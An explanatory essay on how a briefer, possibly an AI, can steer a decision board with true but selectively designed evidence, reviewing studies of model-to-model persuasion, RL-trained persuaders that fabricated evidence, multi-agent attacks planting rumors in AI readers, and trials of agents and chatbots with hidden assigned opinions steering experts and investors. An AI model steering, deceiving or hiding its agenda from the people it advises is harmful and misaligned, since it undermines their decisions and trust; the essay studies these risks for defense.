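The best plan rejects 40 projects that are all bad, so the company needs a review that can identify them with certainty. If its only evidence is the earlier pilot study, it can win at most about 49 approvals, by recommending all 45 projects with favorable results and about 4 of the other 55, picked at random. Adding those 4 lowers the board's posterior for recommended projects from 0.53 to 0.5. A company that learns more about its projects can inform its board better and also steer it further.

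The company loses far more by underestimating the board's threshold than by overestimating it. If it aims for a posterior of 0.5 and the threshold is really 0.45, it still wins 60 approvals, about seven fewer than it could have. If the threshold is really 0.55, it wins none. Overestimating the board's prior can also lose every approval. If the prior is 0.25 instead of 0.3, the usual plan brings the board only to 0.44, and the board rejects everything. A company that is unsure therefore needs a wider safety margin. That margin benefits the board, which gives the board a reason to keep its threshold secret.

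### Learning the threshold from votes or from a simulation

The company can learn the board's threshold from its votes. Suppose the company knows only that the threshold is between 0.3 and 1. It starts with a plan in which a favorable report moves the board's belief to 0.65 and an unfavorable one moves it to 0. If the board approves after a favorable report, the threshold is at most 0.65, and the company tries 0.475 next. Each vote on a favorable report halves the range. If the true threshold is 0.5, seven such votes narrow it to between 0.497 and 0.502. Not every project produces a favorable report, so this takes about 12 projects on average. From then on, the company can win approval for 59.7 projects in 100.

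*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) uses this kind of binary search on a principal who misjudges evidence by an unknown amount. Unlike in the example, real voters make random mistakes and their thresholds vary, so a company would have to repeat each step several times. But the loss from learning stays small over a long relationship. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) proves that, for a briefer that doesn't know the prior, total loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of decisions when the principal chooses between two actions. With two states, going from a thousand decisions to a million raises the bound on that loss by about 15 percent.

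Learning the payoffs takes longer when there are more actions to choose from. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) finds that even a briefer that knows the prior needs about twice as many rounds to get twice as close to the best plan.

A company might be able to experiment on a simulation of its board instead of the board itself. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) let the briefer query a simulation of the principal before committing to a plan. Each query describes a plan and a message, and the simulation returns the action she would take. For yes-or-no decisions, they give an efficient method for choosing a limited number of queries that gets the briefer as close as desired to the best it could do. If the principal can see the final plan, knowing about the simulation helps her no more than knowing the briefer's motive does.

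A language model trained on past briefings and votes could simulate the board, so the seven steps would use up no projects. If the simulation put the threshold even slightly too low, the company would lose every approval, so it would want a safety margin or a few real votes to confirm the threshold.

### How much protection the computation gives

With two actions and one threshold, finding the best plan takes one line of arithmetic. Finding it can be much harder for larger decisions, as Dughmi and Xu showed for options with different payoff distributions. When the options' payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution, their method finds the exact best plan efficiently. A simpler plan, which reports on each option separately, achieves at least 63 percent of the best payoff. Several AI agents could therefore each write a briefing on one option, without coordinating, and still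 have most of the influence that the best plan would give them.

Uncertainty about the principal herself can also make the best plan hard to compute. *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (2021) discusses a version of the problem in which her payoffs depend on a random type. Even approximating the best plan is then "NP-hard" with as few as three actions, so probably no efficient method works in every case. This result doesn't cover a board that only approves or rejects. The method of Harris and colleagues handles a yes-or-no principal of unknown type, provided that the possible types can be ranked from more to less skeptical, so a board shouldn't assume it is safe because the calculation is hard.

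### Language models persuading other language models

A model that can calculate a plan may still be unable to carry it out in prose. Cheng and You took claims from four collections of human arguments, including a Reddit debating forum, and had one model try to persuade another to support them. The receiver was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that rated its position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The table shows the average change in its position over 475 cases.

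| Persuader | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after training | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The small model in the last row was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for moving the receiver. Training nearly doubled its three-round gain, but the gain was still far smaller than the large models'.

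The choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of persuader. DeepSeek-R1 moved a different small model, Mistral-7B, by 1.48 points in a single round, and even the untrained 3B model moved it by 1.21. Cheng and You also had 45 people review 149 transcripts, and their ratings indicated that the Llama receiver's shifts in position were mostly reasonable in direction and size. The reviewers were rating a model's shifts, so the study doesn't show how far they would have moved themselves.

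Persuaders gained most when the receiver started with medium or high confidence in the claim, which fits the theory. But the largest gains are too big for Bayesian persuasion to explain. Suppose a rational receiver picks the point on the scale nearest to its expected position. That expected position can't rise on average, because posteriors average to the prior, so a persuader can gain only from rounding, by at most one point. DeepSeek-R1's average gain of 1.27 points exceeds that limit. Either the claims were better supported than the receiver first thought, or the receiver failed to allow for hearing only one side.

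The experiment also didn't require the persuaders to commit to a plan or keep their claims true, which are the theory's other main conditions. It therefore shows that models can persuade other models, and that practice helps, but not that they do it by designing evidence. The persuaders were older models, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* comes closer to the theory because its persuaders describe a reporting plan as they argue. For example, a car seller might tell the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance the seller is lying. The experiment used eight models as persuaders and five as readers on 100 test cases. When GPT-5 received the priors and payoffs and presented the calculation, readers accepted 98 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a simple appeal. When it had to infer the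 numbers and argued in everyday language, they accepted 96 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a simple appeal. The acceptance rate for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, rose from 51 to 95 percent after training on about 1,700 successful dialogues.

The paper attributes these gains to Bayesian reasoning by the readers, but that is hard to reconcile with an approval rate of 98 percent. If readers update correctly and the states occur as often as they expect, the approval rate can't exceed the prior divided by the threshold. Their priors would therefore have had to average at least 98 percent of their thresholds. The readers may have been that close to accepting already. But each message also included the calculation and the conclusion that accepting was best, and some readers may simply have followed it.

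### Models that reveal more than they need to

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether models hide information when their interests differ from the reader's. A model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a reader who tries to guess it. The model's payoff is highest when the guess is too high by a fixed amount, called the bias, which is between 0.01 and 0.12. Cheap-talk theory predicts that the model will give only a range, which widens as the bias grows. With a bias of 0.12, it should say only whether the number is above or below 0.26.

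The eight models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, instead typically stated the number plus their bias. A reader who has seen enough examples can subtract the bias to recover the number. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, their messages scored between 0.82 and 0.96, while the theory predicts 0.18 to 0.53. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

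This is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. In this game, the model's average loss equals the reader's average squared error plus the square of the bias. No message can change the bias, so Bayesian persuasion recommends that a briefer bound to its plan reveal everything, as the models did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues similarly point out that vagueness wouldn't have helped the models against the reader in their study, and that their results don't show what models would do where vagueness helps. The board's company is in a situation where it does help.

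The ability to be strategically vague does seem to be there. When the researchers told the models how many ranges to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84 to 99 percent of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, while older models without extended reasoning never did. (The formula for the ranges is standard, so the models may have remembered it.)

### Slanting a fixed set of true facts

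*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) is the most direct test of steering by true statements. Each of its 160 scenarios describes someone facing a decision and lists six facts, three for and three against. A model writes a neutral summary, then a second one for an institution that wants, say, more people to sign up. Both summaries draw on the same facts, which the researchers stipulated to be true, so any difference between the summaries comes from the institution's goal.

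The twelve model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, kept nearly all the unfavorable facts, 99.6 percent in neutral summaries and 98.5 percent in summaries written for the institution. But when writing for the institution, they put favorable facts first about 11 percentage points more often. Every model also described the facts in more favorable terms, for example by turning a cost of $8,900 into "just $8,900". These shifts in order and wording were largest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and close to zero for most models in legal ones.

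Such a summary is a risk to readers whose confidence depends on tone and order, but a board that cared only about the content of the six facts would lose nothing from it. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models framing as a change in the principal's prior before any evidence arrives. Suppose an upbeat introduction raises the board's prior from 0.3 to 0.4, while the true share of good projects stays at 30 percent. The company can then recommend two thirds of the bad projects instead of three sevenths. The board approves about 77 of every 100 projects and decides correctly on about 53, compared with 70 if it had no briefing.

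Dütting and colleagues used language models to predict how readers would respond to a slogan and to search for better ones. They prove that finding the best framing for a fixed reporting plan is hard even to approximate, and that a small error about the reader can change the result sharply. Choosing the framing and the plan together is easier and less sensitive to such errors. An AI-run company that controls both its studies and its prose can choose the two together.

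JANUS gave its models their facts, so it doesn't test whether they can steer by choosing which facts to collect, the part of steering that matters most in the theory. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave the persuader more freedom. A team of AI agents selected true fragments about a public event and arranged them into social media posts that suggested a rumor without stating it. One set of posts placed a police officer at the start of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and later reported his death. The model reading them concluded that he was the first victim, which none of the posts established.

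Twelve of the fourteen models tested accepted more than 65 percent of the 1,090 rumors. Much of the success depended on using the full team of agents, which succeeded 77 percent of the time on the *Charlie Hebdo* rumors, compared with 27 percent for a single agent with one prompt. Acceptance stayed above 50 percent even when five readers took a majority vote or another model reviewed their reports.

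These readers made errors of inference, so this isn't Bayesian persuasion either. A rational reader would ask why she was seeing these fragments and not others. But the result matters to a board that uses AI to summarize or check its briefings, because true statements can mislead the AI too. Hu and colleagues improved decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points with a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim.

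### Training to persuade can make a model less truthful

A company's AI system might learn to steer simply because its training rewards approvals. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied how such training affects truthfulness. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. Over three exchanges, the prosecutor tried to raise the juror's probability of convicting, and its reward was essentially the size of the increase.

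When the juror's belief in guilt started at 0.1, one model raised it by an average of 0.49 before training and the other by 0.37. After training, both raised it by an average of 0.86. The real evidence hadn't changed, but the prosecutors' fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. They also more often misrepresented real evidence and pressured the juror to change its mind. Fabrication increased even in two settings outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

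The reward partly explains this, because no prosecutor could expect to earn anything from a Bayesian juror who knew the reporting plan. Training therefore favors whatever the juror fails to discount, probably including invented evidence. The experiment illustrates the risk of optimizing against a trusting reader, but it doesn't show that a briefer facing a careful board would need to lie.

The work by Wei and colleagues shows that a company can't assume training will make a model steer truthfully. Some of the false claims may not have been deliberate, because models with more training were more likely to accept an invented claim when asked whether it was a true fact about the case. Teaching the models to recognize fabrications made them almost perfect at it but barely changed how they argued.

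Penalizing bad tactics worked better, cutting the number of different misaligned tactics per trial by more than half, but the prosecutors then became only about 26 or 27 percent more persuasive than at the start. Most of the reduction came from coercive tactics, while distortions of the evidence were harder to remove. A company that penalized only outright falsehoods might well produce a system that misrepresents real evidence.

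### Persuading people with accurate claims only

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how much an accuracy rule weakens a persuader. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the model to argue for the theory.

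| Model | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect when arguing for the theories by about two thirds, but hardly changed its effect when arguing against them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. In those conversations, belief fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2 usually didn't argue for the theory, even though its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

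When the model did follow its instructions, it kept 64 percent of the standard model's effect. A few of its claims were still false, but even the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead, such as stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Lying more didn't reliably persuade more. Among the three newer models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect.

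An accuracy rule would probably restrain the board's company less than it restrained GPT-4o. About 91 percent of the conspiracy theories were false, and accurate evidence mostly counted against them. But a bad project usually has some real points in its favor, and the company can also choose which studies to run before there are any facts to report.

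## Judging what a principal's endorsement shows

A board worried about being steered could ask its members whether they stand by their decisions, but their answer depends on what they know at the time. Under the company's best plan, the board approves 60 of every 100 projects, 30 of them bad, and correctly rejects the other 40. Four similar questions about those decisions have different answers.

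| Question | Answer under the company's best plan |
|---|---|
| Does the board endorse a decision when it makes it? | Yes, for all 100 |
| Does it still do so after learning how the company designed the briefing? | Yes, for all 100, though it is indifferent about the 60 approvals |
| Does it still do so after learning whether the project was good? | No for 30 of the 60 approvals, yes for the other 70 decisions |
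| Would it have chosen this plan over full disclosure? | No, because it makes 70 correct decisions instead of 100 |

A rational board endorses each decision at the time it makes it, because otherwise it would have decided differently. This is true under full disclosure, no briefing, and every reporting plan in between. The board is also right that the decisions are its own, since it did its own calculation and applied its own standard. Its endorsement is good evidence that it acted on what it knew, but doesn't show who chose that information.

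In the basic theory, the board knows the company's plan and motive from the start, so learning about the design changes nothing. The board is indifferent between keeping and reversing the 60 approvals, because it expects to be right about 30 of them either way. If the company had left a safety margin and aimed for a posterior of 0.55, the board would prefer to keep them.

The question about design is still worth asking, because the answer changes if the company has misled the board about its plan. If the board learned that the company had secretly rerun unfavorable pilots, or that an upbeat introduction had inflated its prior, it would withdraw every approval the pilots had won. That reversal would show that the company had relied on a mistake. If the board stands by its approval, this shows only that the company didn't need the board to be mistaken.

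Once the board learns how the projects turned out, it no longer endorses 30 of the approvals the company obtained, but ordinary uncertainty leads to nearly as many regrets. With the original pilot study, which nobody designed to influence anyone, the board would regret 27 decisions, including 21 approvals of bad projects and 6 rejections of good ones. One regretted decision is therefore weak evidence of steering, although a long record of outcomes can show more. Members' answers also depend on how the question is worded. After a project fails, a member who approved it at even odds might call the decision wrong because it turned out badly, or right because it was reasonable at the time.

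Of these questions, the choice between plans is closest to the definition of steering, and boards rarely consider it unless someone asks them to. Full disclosure may also be impossible because the company doesn't know for certain which projects are good, so the fair comparison is with the most informative briefing it could have given. For example, when the company merged its top two grades, it could have reported all three. The board would have preferred that, but it would have made only two more correct decisions in 100, even though the merger more than doubled approvals.

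A company could also pick a more flattering comparison by asking whether the board would be better off with no briefings. Under the best plan, the true answer would be no, because the board is right 70 times with or without them.

### Comparing preferences before and after

Under the company's best plan, the board's approval threshold is 0.5 before the first briefing and still 0.5 after the hundredth. Someone who suspected the company of influencing the board and surveyed its members at both points would therefore find no change in what they want.

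A survey of the members' general optimism would also show no change, because posteriors average to the prior. The company has changed only which projects the board believes in. A before-and-after survey can detect when a company persuades its board to lower its standards, but that is a different kind of influence, which this company doesn't need.

### Fifty analysts and an agent with assigned opinions

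Real decision makers seldom know a briefer's plan precisely, and they may judge which decisions are their own less accurately than the board does. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a randomized trial that bears on both points. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that people usually assume experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that measures the effects of an action.

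Each analyst spent about an hour using Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, to analyze data about a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidized an advisory service that farms could choose to join. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it, and had decided that a productivity gain of roughly 3 to 4 percent would justify extending it. The analyst had to estimate the gain and recommend what the board should do.

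That involved five decisions, each with two options a competent analyst could defend. Turner (2026) reproduces the list in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' levels, with adjustments | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
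| Farms covered | The full membership | Only the farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | Close it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

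Across the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. If no analyst deliberately went against the agent, the coin flip that decided which option the agent favored also determined 72 percent of the analysts' choices. Their own leanings determined the other 28 percent, and half of those matched the coin by chance.

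*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026), a German account of the trial, reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent argued for the other. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's disagreement raised the switching rate by 53 percentage points. But the agent declared its preference first in 77 percent of decisions, so it usually had no stated view to overturn. In 39 percent of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option.

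The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. The agent's opinion shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), and a difference at least this large would arise about 7 percent of the time if the opinion had no effect. Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. In an analysis that Herdagdelen and colleagues label exploratory, the agent's randomly assigned leanings on the four methods alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the steps that led to it.

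Afterward, 52 percent of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but in justifying their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, in some cases nearly word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that the agent's opinions had been assigned, and analysts who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest.

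Those claims of ownership are partly true. An analyst who accepted four methods from the agent still made the recommendation, by looking at the resulting estimate and deciding what the cooperative should do. But the analyst may not have considered how much those methods had already settled.

Professionals can also be wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed prices influenced their valuations as strongly as they influenced undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted the influence, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

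The trial's design limits how far its results apply. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though an effect of 72 points is too large for the late registration to explain. They also told the agent to take sides, which most companies would not do.

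An agent without assigned opinions still has preferences. When the researchers ran one, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. The coin flips in the trial pushed different analysts in different directions, but a model's own preferences would push every organization that uses it the same way. If their analyses then agreed, the agreement would look like independent confirmation.

### Better work with a hidden lean

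The analysts who followed the agent may have had good reason to. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent.

A smaller study seems to contradict this, but it only compares heavy users of an AI agent with light users. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some speed to break the task down and examine the agent's output. An agent could well improve the average analysis even if the people who rely on it most catch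 fewer of its errors.

The fall in serious flaws is relative to an analyst without the agent, just as the company might compare its briefings with no briefing at all. It is a good reason to use an agent, but it doesn't show whether an agent that argues for one side is better than an equally capable agent that presents both, which is the comparison needed to judge steering.

### Why choosing a method resembles choosing a reporting plan

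All of the agent's advice was about how to find out whether the farm service worked, not about whether it did. But a method, like a pilot study, has its own chances of producing a favorable result when the service is worthwhile and when it isn't, so choosing a method amounts to choosing a reporting plan. For example, if the service leads farms to spend more on fertilizer, yield per hectare may rise while yield per unit of cost stays flat.

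Suppose the board's company can evaluate projects by either of two measures. One has the same error rates as the pilot study, and the other is stricter.

| Measure | Good projects passed (of 30) | Bad projects passed (of 70) | Approvals | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 24 | 21 | 45 | 73 |
| Strict | 12 | 9 | 21 | 73 |

Each measure leads the board to 27 mistakes in every 100 decisions. Since the board minds both kinds of mistake equally, it has no reason to prefer either measure, and an expert reviewer could find nothing wrong with either. The company gets more than twice as many approvals with the lenient measure. The board could know all these figures, approve the choice of measure in advance and endorse every decision that follows.

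A company can do more harm if it looks at the results before choosing a measure. Suppose the two measures' errors are independent, and the company calculates both and reports whichever is favorable. A good project then gets a favorable report 88 percent of the time and a bad one 39 percent of the time, so a project with a favorable report has a 0.49 chance of being good. A board that knew this would reject every project, while a board that believed the company always used the lenient measure would approve about 54.

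AI agents seem more likely to choose methods that suit a conclusion when they have more freedom. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), researchers had agents estimate how an exposure affects disease, and described the exposure in ways that either fitted or opposed what a model would already believe. With the model GLM-5.2, how often agents reached a given conclusion differed by 88 percentage points between the two descriptions. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified the variables measured after the exposure, a hint to leave them out.

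*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found almost no such effect in a different setting. The researchers told two coding agents to hold an anti-immigration view before they analyzed data on immigration. Both agents' average estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, while human researchers' estimates shifted in the direction of their politics. Both findings can be right, because a bias can affect an estimate only if some defensible method would produce the biased answer. A board that names the quantity it wants before anyone sees the data leaves less room to choose such a method.

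### Deference or rational updating

The analysts in Anthropic's trial may have followed the agent because its arguments persuaded them, or because going along was easier. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave this open, and most of their measurements fit both explanations.

A rational analyst could often have followed the agent. Suppose an analyst believes, from past experience, that the agent picks the better option 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the analyst should then follow the agent unless already more than 80 percent sure of the alternative. People new to farming will seldom be that sure when both options are defensible. A persuaded person would also repeat the agent's arguments afterward.

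The analysts gave the agent's preference more weight than it deserved. Its arguments might have been sound, but a coin flip determined its preference, which therefore carried no information about which option was better. A principal in Bayesian persuasion would have known that. The trial therefore tests people who trust a briefer without knowing its reporting plan, which is probably more common than the situation in the theory.

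The 39 percent of decisions in which analysts took no position and asked no question look more like deference, although a busy expert might reasonably not spend time choosing between two acceptable methods. According to IT之家, analysts with more experience, more education or less trust in AI were not reliably better at resisting the agent. This counts somewhat against the idea that only credulous people go along with it, but 50 participants are too few to rule out moderate differences between groups. A follow-up could tell analysts about the coin flips and let them choose again. Those who had found the arguments convincing would have some reason to keep their choices, unlike those who had relied on the agent's judgment.

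The limit on steering protects a board only if it reasons as the theory assumes. A rational board approves at most 60 projects in 100. If a deferential board followed 86 percent of recommendations whatever their quality, a company that recommended everything would win 86 approvals, and the board would make the right decision on about 36 of the 100 projects. Nobody has shown that boards defer this much on approvals, and the weaker effect on the analysts' final recommendation suggests that people may resist more when a decision has clear consequences.

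### Advisers told to promote the worse option

Anthropic's agent argued for one of two defensible options, so following its advice was not an error. Two other trials in 2026 gave the adviser a worse option to promote. They show how people rate advice that has harmed them, but their advisers were allowed to make false statements.

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published the first study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. The 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each problem had one best option and three inferior ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One adviser was neutral. Another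 had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points for leading the user to a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior options and none for the best one. A third had the same goal plus a set of established influence tactics.

The two biased advisers made participants' odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five to eight times as high. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in financial problems and 20 in emotional ones. Adding the influence tactics did not reliably increase the shift.

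Most participants still called the two biased advisers helpful. In financial problems, 86.8 and 78.9 percent did so, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral adviser. In emotional problems, the figures were 86.5 and 75.6 percent, compared with 87.2 percent. The biased advisers were rated lower, but not by enough to identify one from a single user's opinion. A few participants said without prompting that they had noticed a possible ulterior motive.

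The choices were hypothetical, and no truthful adviser could recommend some of the inferior options, including a product that doesn't exist. The trial therefore shows more about how people judge advice than about what true evidence can do.

The other trial used real money and a question with a provably correct answer. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment with 3,700 participants in the analysis, of whom 2,300 acted as investors and the rest as advisers or banks. Each investor first decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged 2 units on each purchase and 9 percent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 percent.

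For any given investment, one provider is better whatever the index does. If an investor puts in $x$ units each period, the first provider leaves $0.91(x-2)$ after fees, before any growth, and the second leaves $0.97(x-6)$. Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so the first provider is better when $x$ is 66 or less, and the second when it is 67 or more.

Investors in the advice groups could consult an adviser before choosing a provider. The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, could identify the better provider 99 percent of the time when asked neutrally. In the experiment, it was randomly assigned a provider to promote. *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (Evidence Investor, 2026) says the chatbot was instructed to steer the investor subtly and never admit to being committed to one provider. The human advisers earned a commission if the investor picked their assigned provider.

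| Source of advice | Correct choices when it promoted the better provider | Correct choices when it promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, financial interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Lay adviser on commission | 80% | 49% |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64 percent of investors chose correctly. The table's second row is most relevant to a board that already knows its company wants approvals. Investors in that row knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. Their decisions were statistically indistinguishable from those of investors who heard nothing about a bank. Herweg argued in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026) that disclosing the use of AI isn't enough, because the system's objectives and the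 interests behind it are what matter.

Competence may not protect a board. Among investors who put in 67 units or more, 88 percent chose correctly on their own, but only 48 percent did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse provider.

The chatbot could have achieved much of this with true statements. An investor who puts in 45 units a period should choose the provider with the 9 percent fee, yet an adviser could truthfully point out that the other provider's percentage fee is only a third as high. About nine in ten AI conversations mentioned the fees. But the researchers didn't require the chatbot to be truthful, so their results can't show how much influence it would have had under such a rule.

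The averages fit the theory surprisingly well. The chatbot promoted each provider about half the time, so an investor who knew its instructions would learn nothing from its recommendation. Across both conditions, about 61 percent of investors with the neutral chatbot chose correctly, close to the 64 percent with no advice. The advice changed many decisions without making them more accurate overall, as it would under the company's best plan.

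Investors who received bad advice were nearly as satisfied as those who received good advice. They rated the neutral chatbot 3.75 out of 5 when it had promoted the worse provider and 4.08 when it had promoted the better one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt an audit, in addition to comparing the products themselves. But a single board that rates its briefings 3.75 out of 5 lacks the many ratings and the comparison group of well-advised customers needed to tell whether that score is unusually low.

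### Is selecting true evidence manipulation?

The biased advisers in these trials hid their aims, and few people would hesitate to call that manipulation. The company in the board example is a harder case because it tells the board its plan, its motive and every result, and the board reasons correctly from them. Philosophers who write about manipulation have disagreements that would lead them to different conclusions about whether the company manipulates the board.

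One approach looks for a fault in how the influenced person ends up thinking. Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), treats manipulation as an attempt to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals that govern them. If the ideal is that a belief should fit the evidence, the company is innocent, because the evidence supports a posterior of exactly 0.5. The company is easier to fault if the ideal is that a belief should be true, since it wants the board to take bad projects more seriously than they deserve.

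Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence. On that view, the chatbot was manipulating people because it concealed its instructions, but the company isn't, because it published its plan. A defender of the company could add that every briefing leaves something out, so if selection alone were manipulation, every board briefing would be manipulative.

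Moti Gorin takes the opposite view in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), arguing that someone can manipulate people by giving them good reasons, if the influencer does not care whether those reasons support the action. The company fits this description. It cares whether a project is good only because the board does, and it would recommend all 100 if the board would approve them. The usual reply is that lawyers and salespeople also argue for whatever serves their side, and their audiences expect it. But a judge normally hears from an opposing lawyer, while the board hears only from the company.

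People also disagree about whether avoiding falsehood makes the company's conduct any better. Many people have long held that misleading someone with a true statement is less bad than lying, partly because the listener draws the false conclusion herself. Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is generally no better than lying.

Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) separates three ideas that people in the dispute tend to conflate, and avoids the word "manipulation". A *lie* is a statement that the speaker believes is false, given the accepted meaning of the words. *Deception* depends on how the listener interprets a message, and occurs when the speaker knowingly leaves the listener with a less accurate belief than another available message would have. *Damage* depends on the consequences for the listener. Sobel shows that deception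 doesn't require lying and can happen even when the listener understands the speaker's strategy perfectly.

Suppose the company knows that a project is bad and could send either report. "This project passed our review" is true, so it isn't a lie. But it is deceptive, because it leaves the board believing the project has a 0.5 chance of being good, when a "reject" would have lowered that to 0. It also does harm, because the board then approves a project it should have rejected. This happens in 30 of the 60 approvals. For the other 30, the project is good, so "approve" is the more accurate report and neither deceives nor harms anyone. The board can therefore be right about the odds across all 60 approvals and still be deceived in half of them.

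The verdict changes if the company fixes the review in advance and sends whatever result it produces without knowing more than the board does. The company then never chooses a message that it knows to be less accurate. It chooses only the design of the review, before it knows anything about any particular project, and Sobel's definition of deception doesn't readily apply to that choice. The board makes the same 30 mistakes in either case, but the commitment that gives the company its influence also gives it a defense against the charge of deception.

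Anthropic's agent couldn't deceive the analysts about which method was correct, because both were defensible. But they didn't know that it was arguing for one side on instruction, and it could have told them. By Sobel's standard, it deceived them by staying silent about how much weight its preference deserved, even if everything it told them about the data was true.

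## Looking for steering in the record of briefings and outcomes

Members' opinions of their own decisions reveal little about steering, but if the board keeps every briefing and later learns how the projects turned out, an auditor can compare the two. But with some of the most natural comparisons, the auditor would find nothing wrong with the company's best plan.

### Audits that the best plan passes

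Fact-checking finds nothing because every statement in the briefings is true.

A more demanding auditor might check *calibration*, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. The company passes this test too, because half of the projects it recommends at even odds are good and none of those it rejects are.

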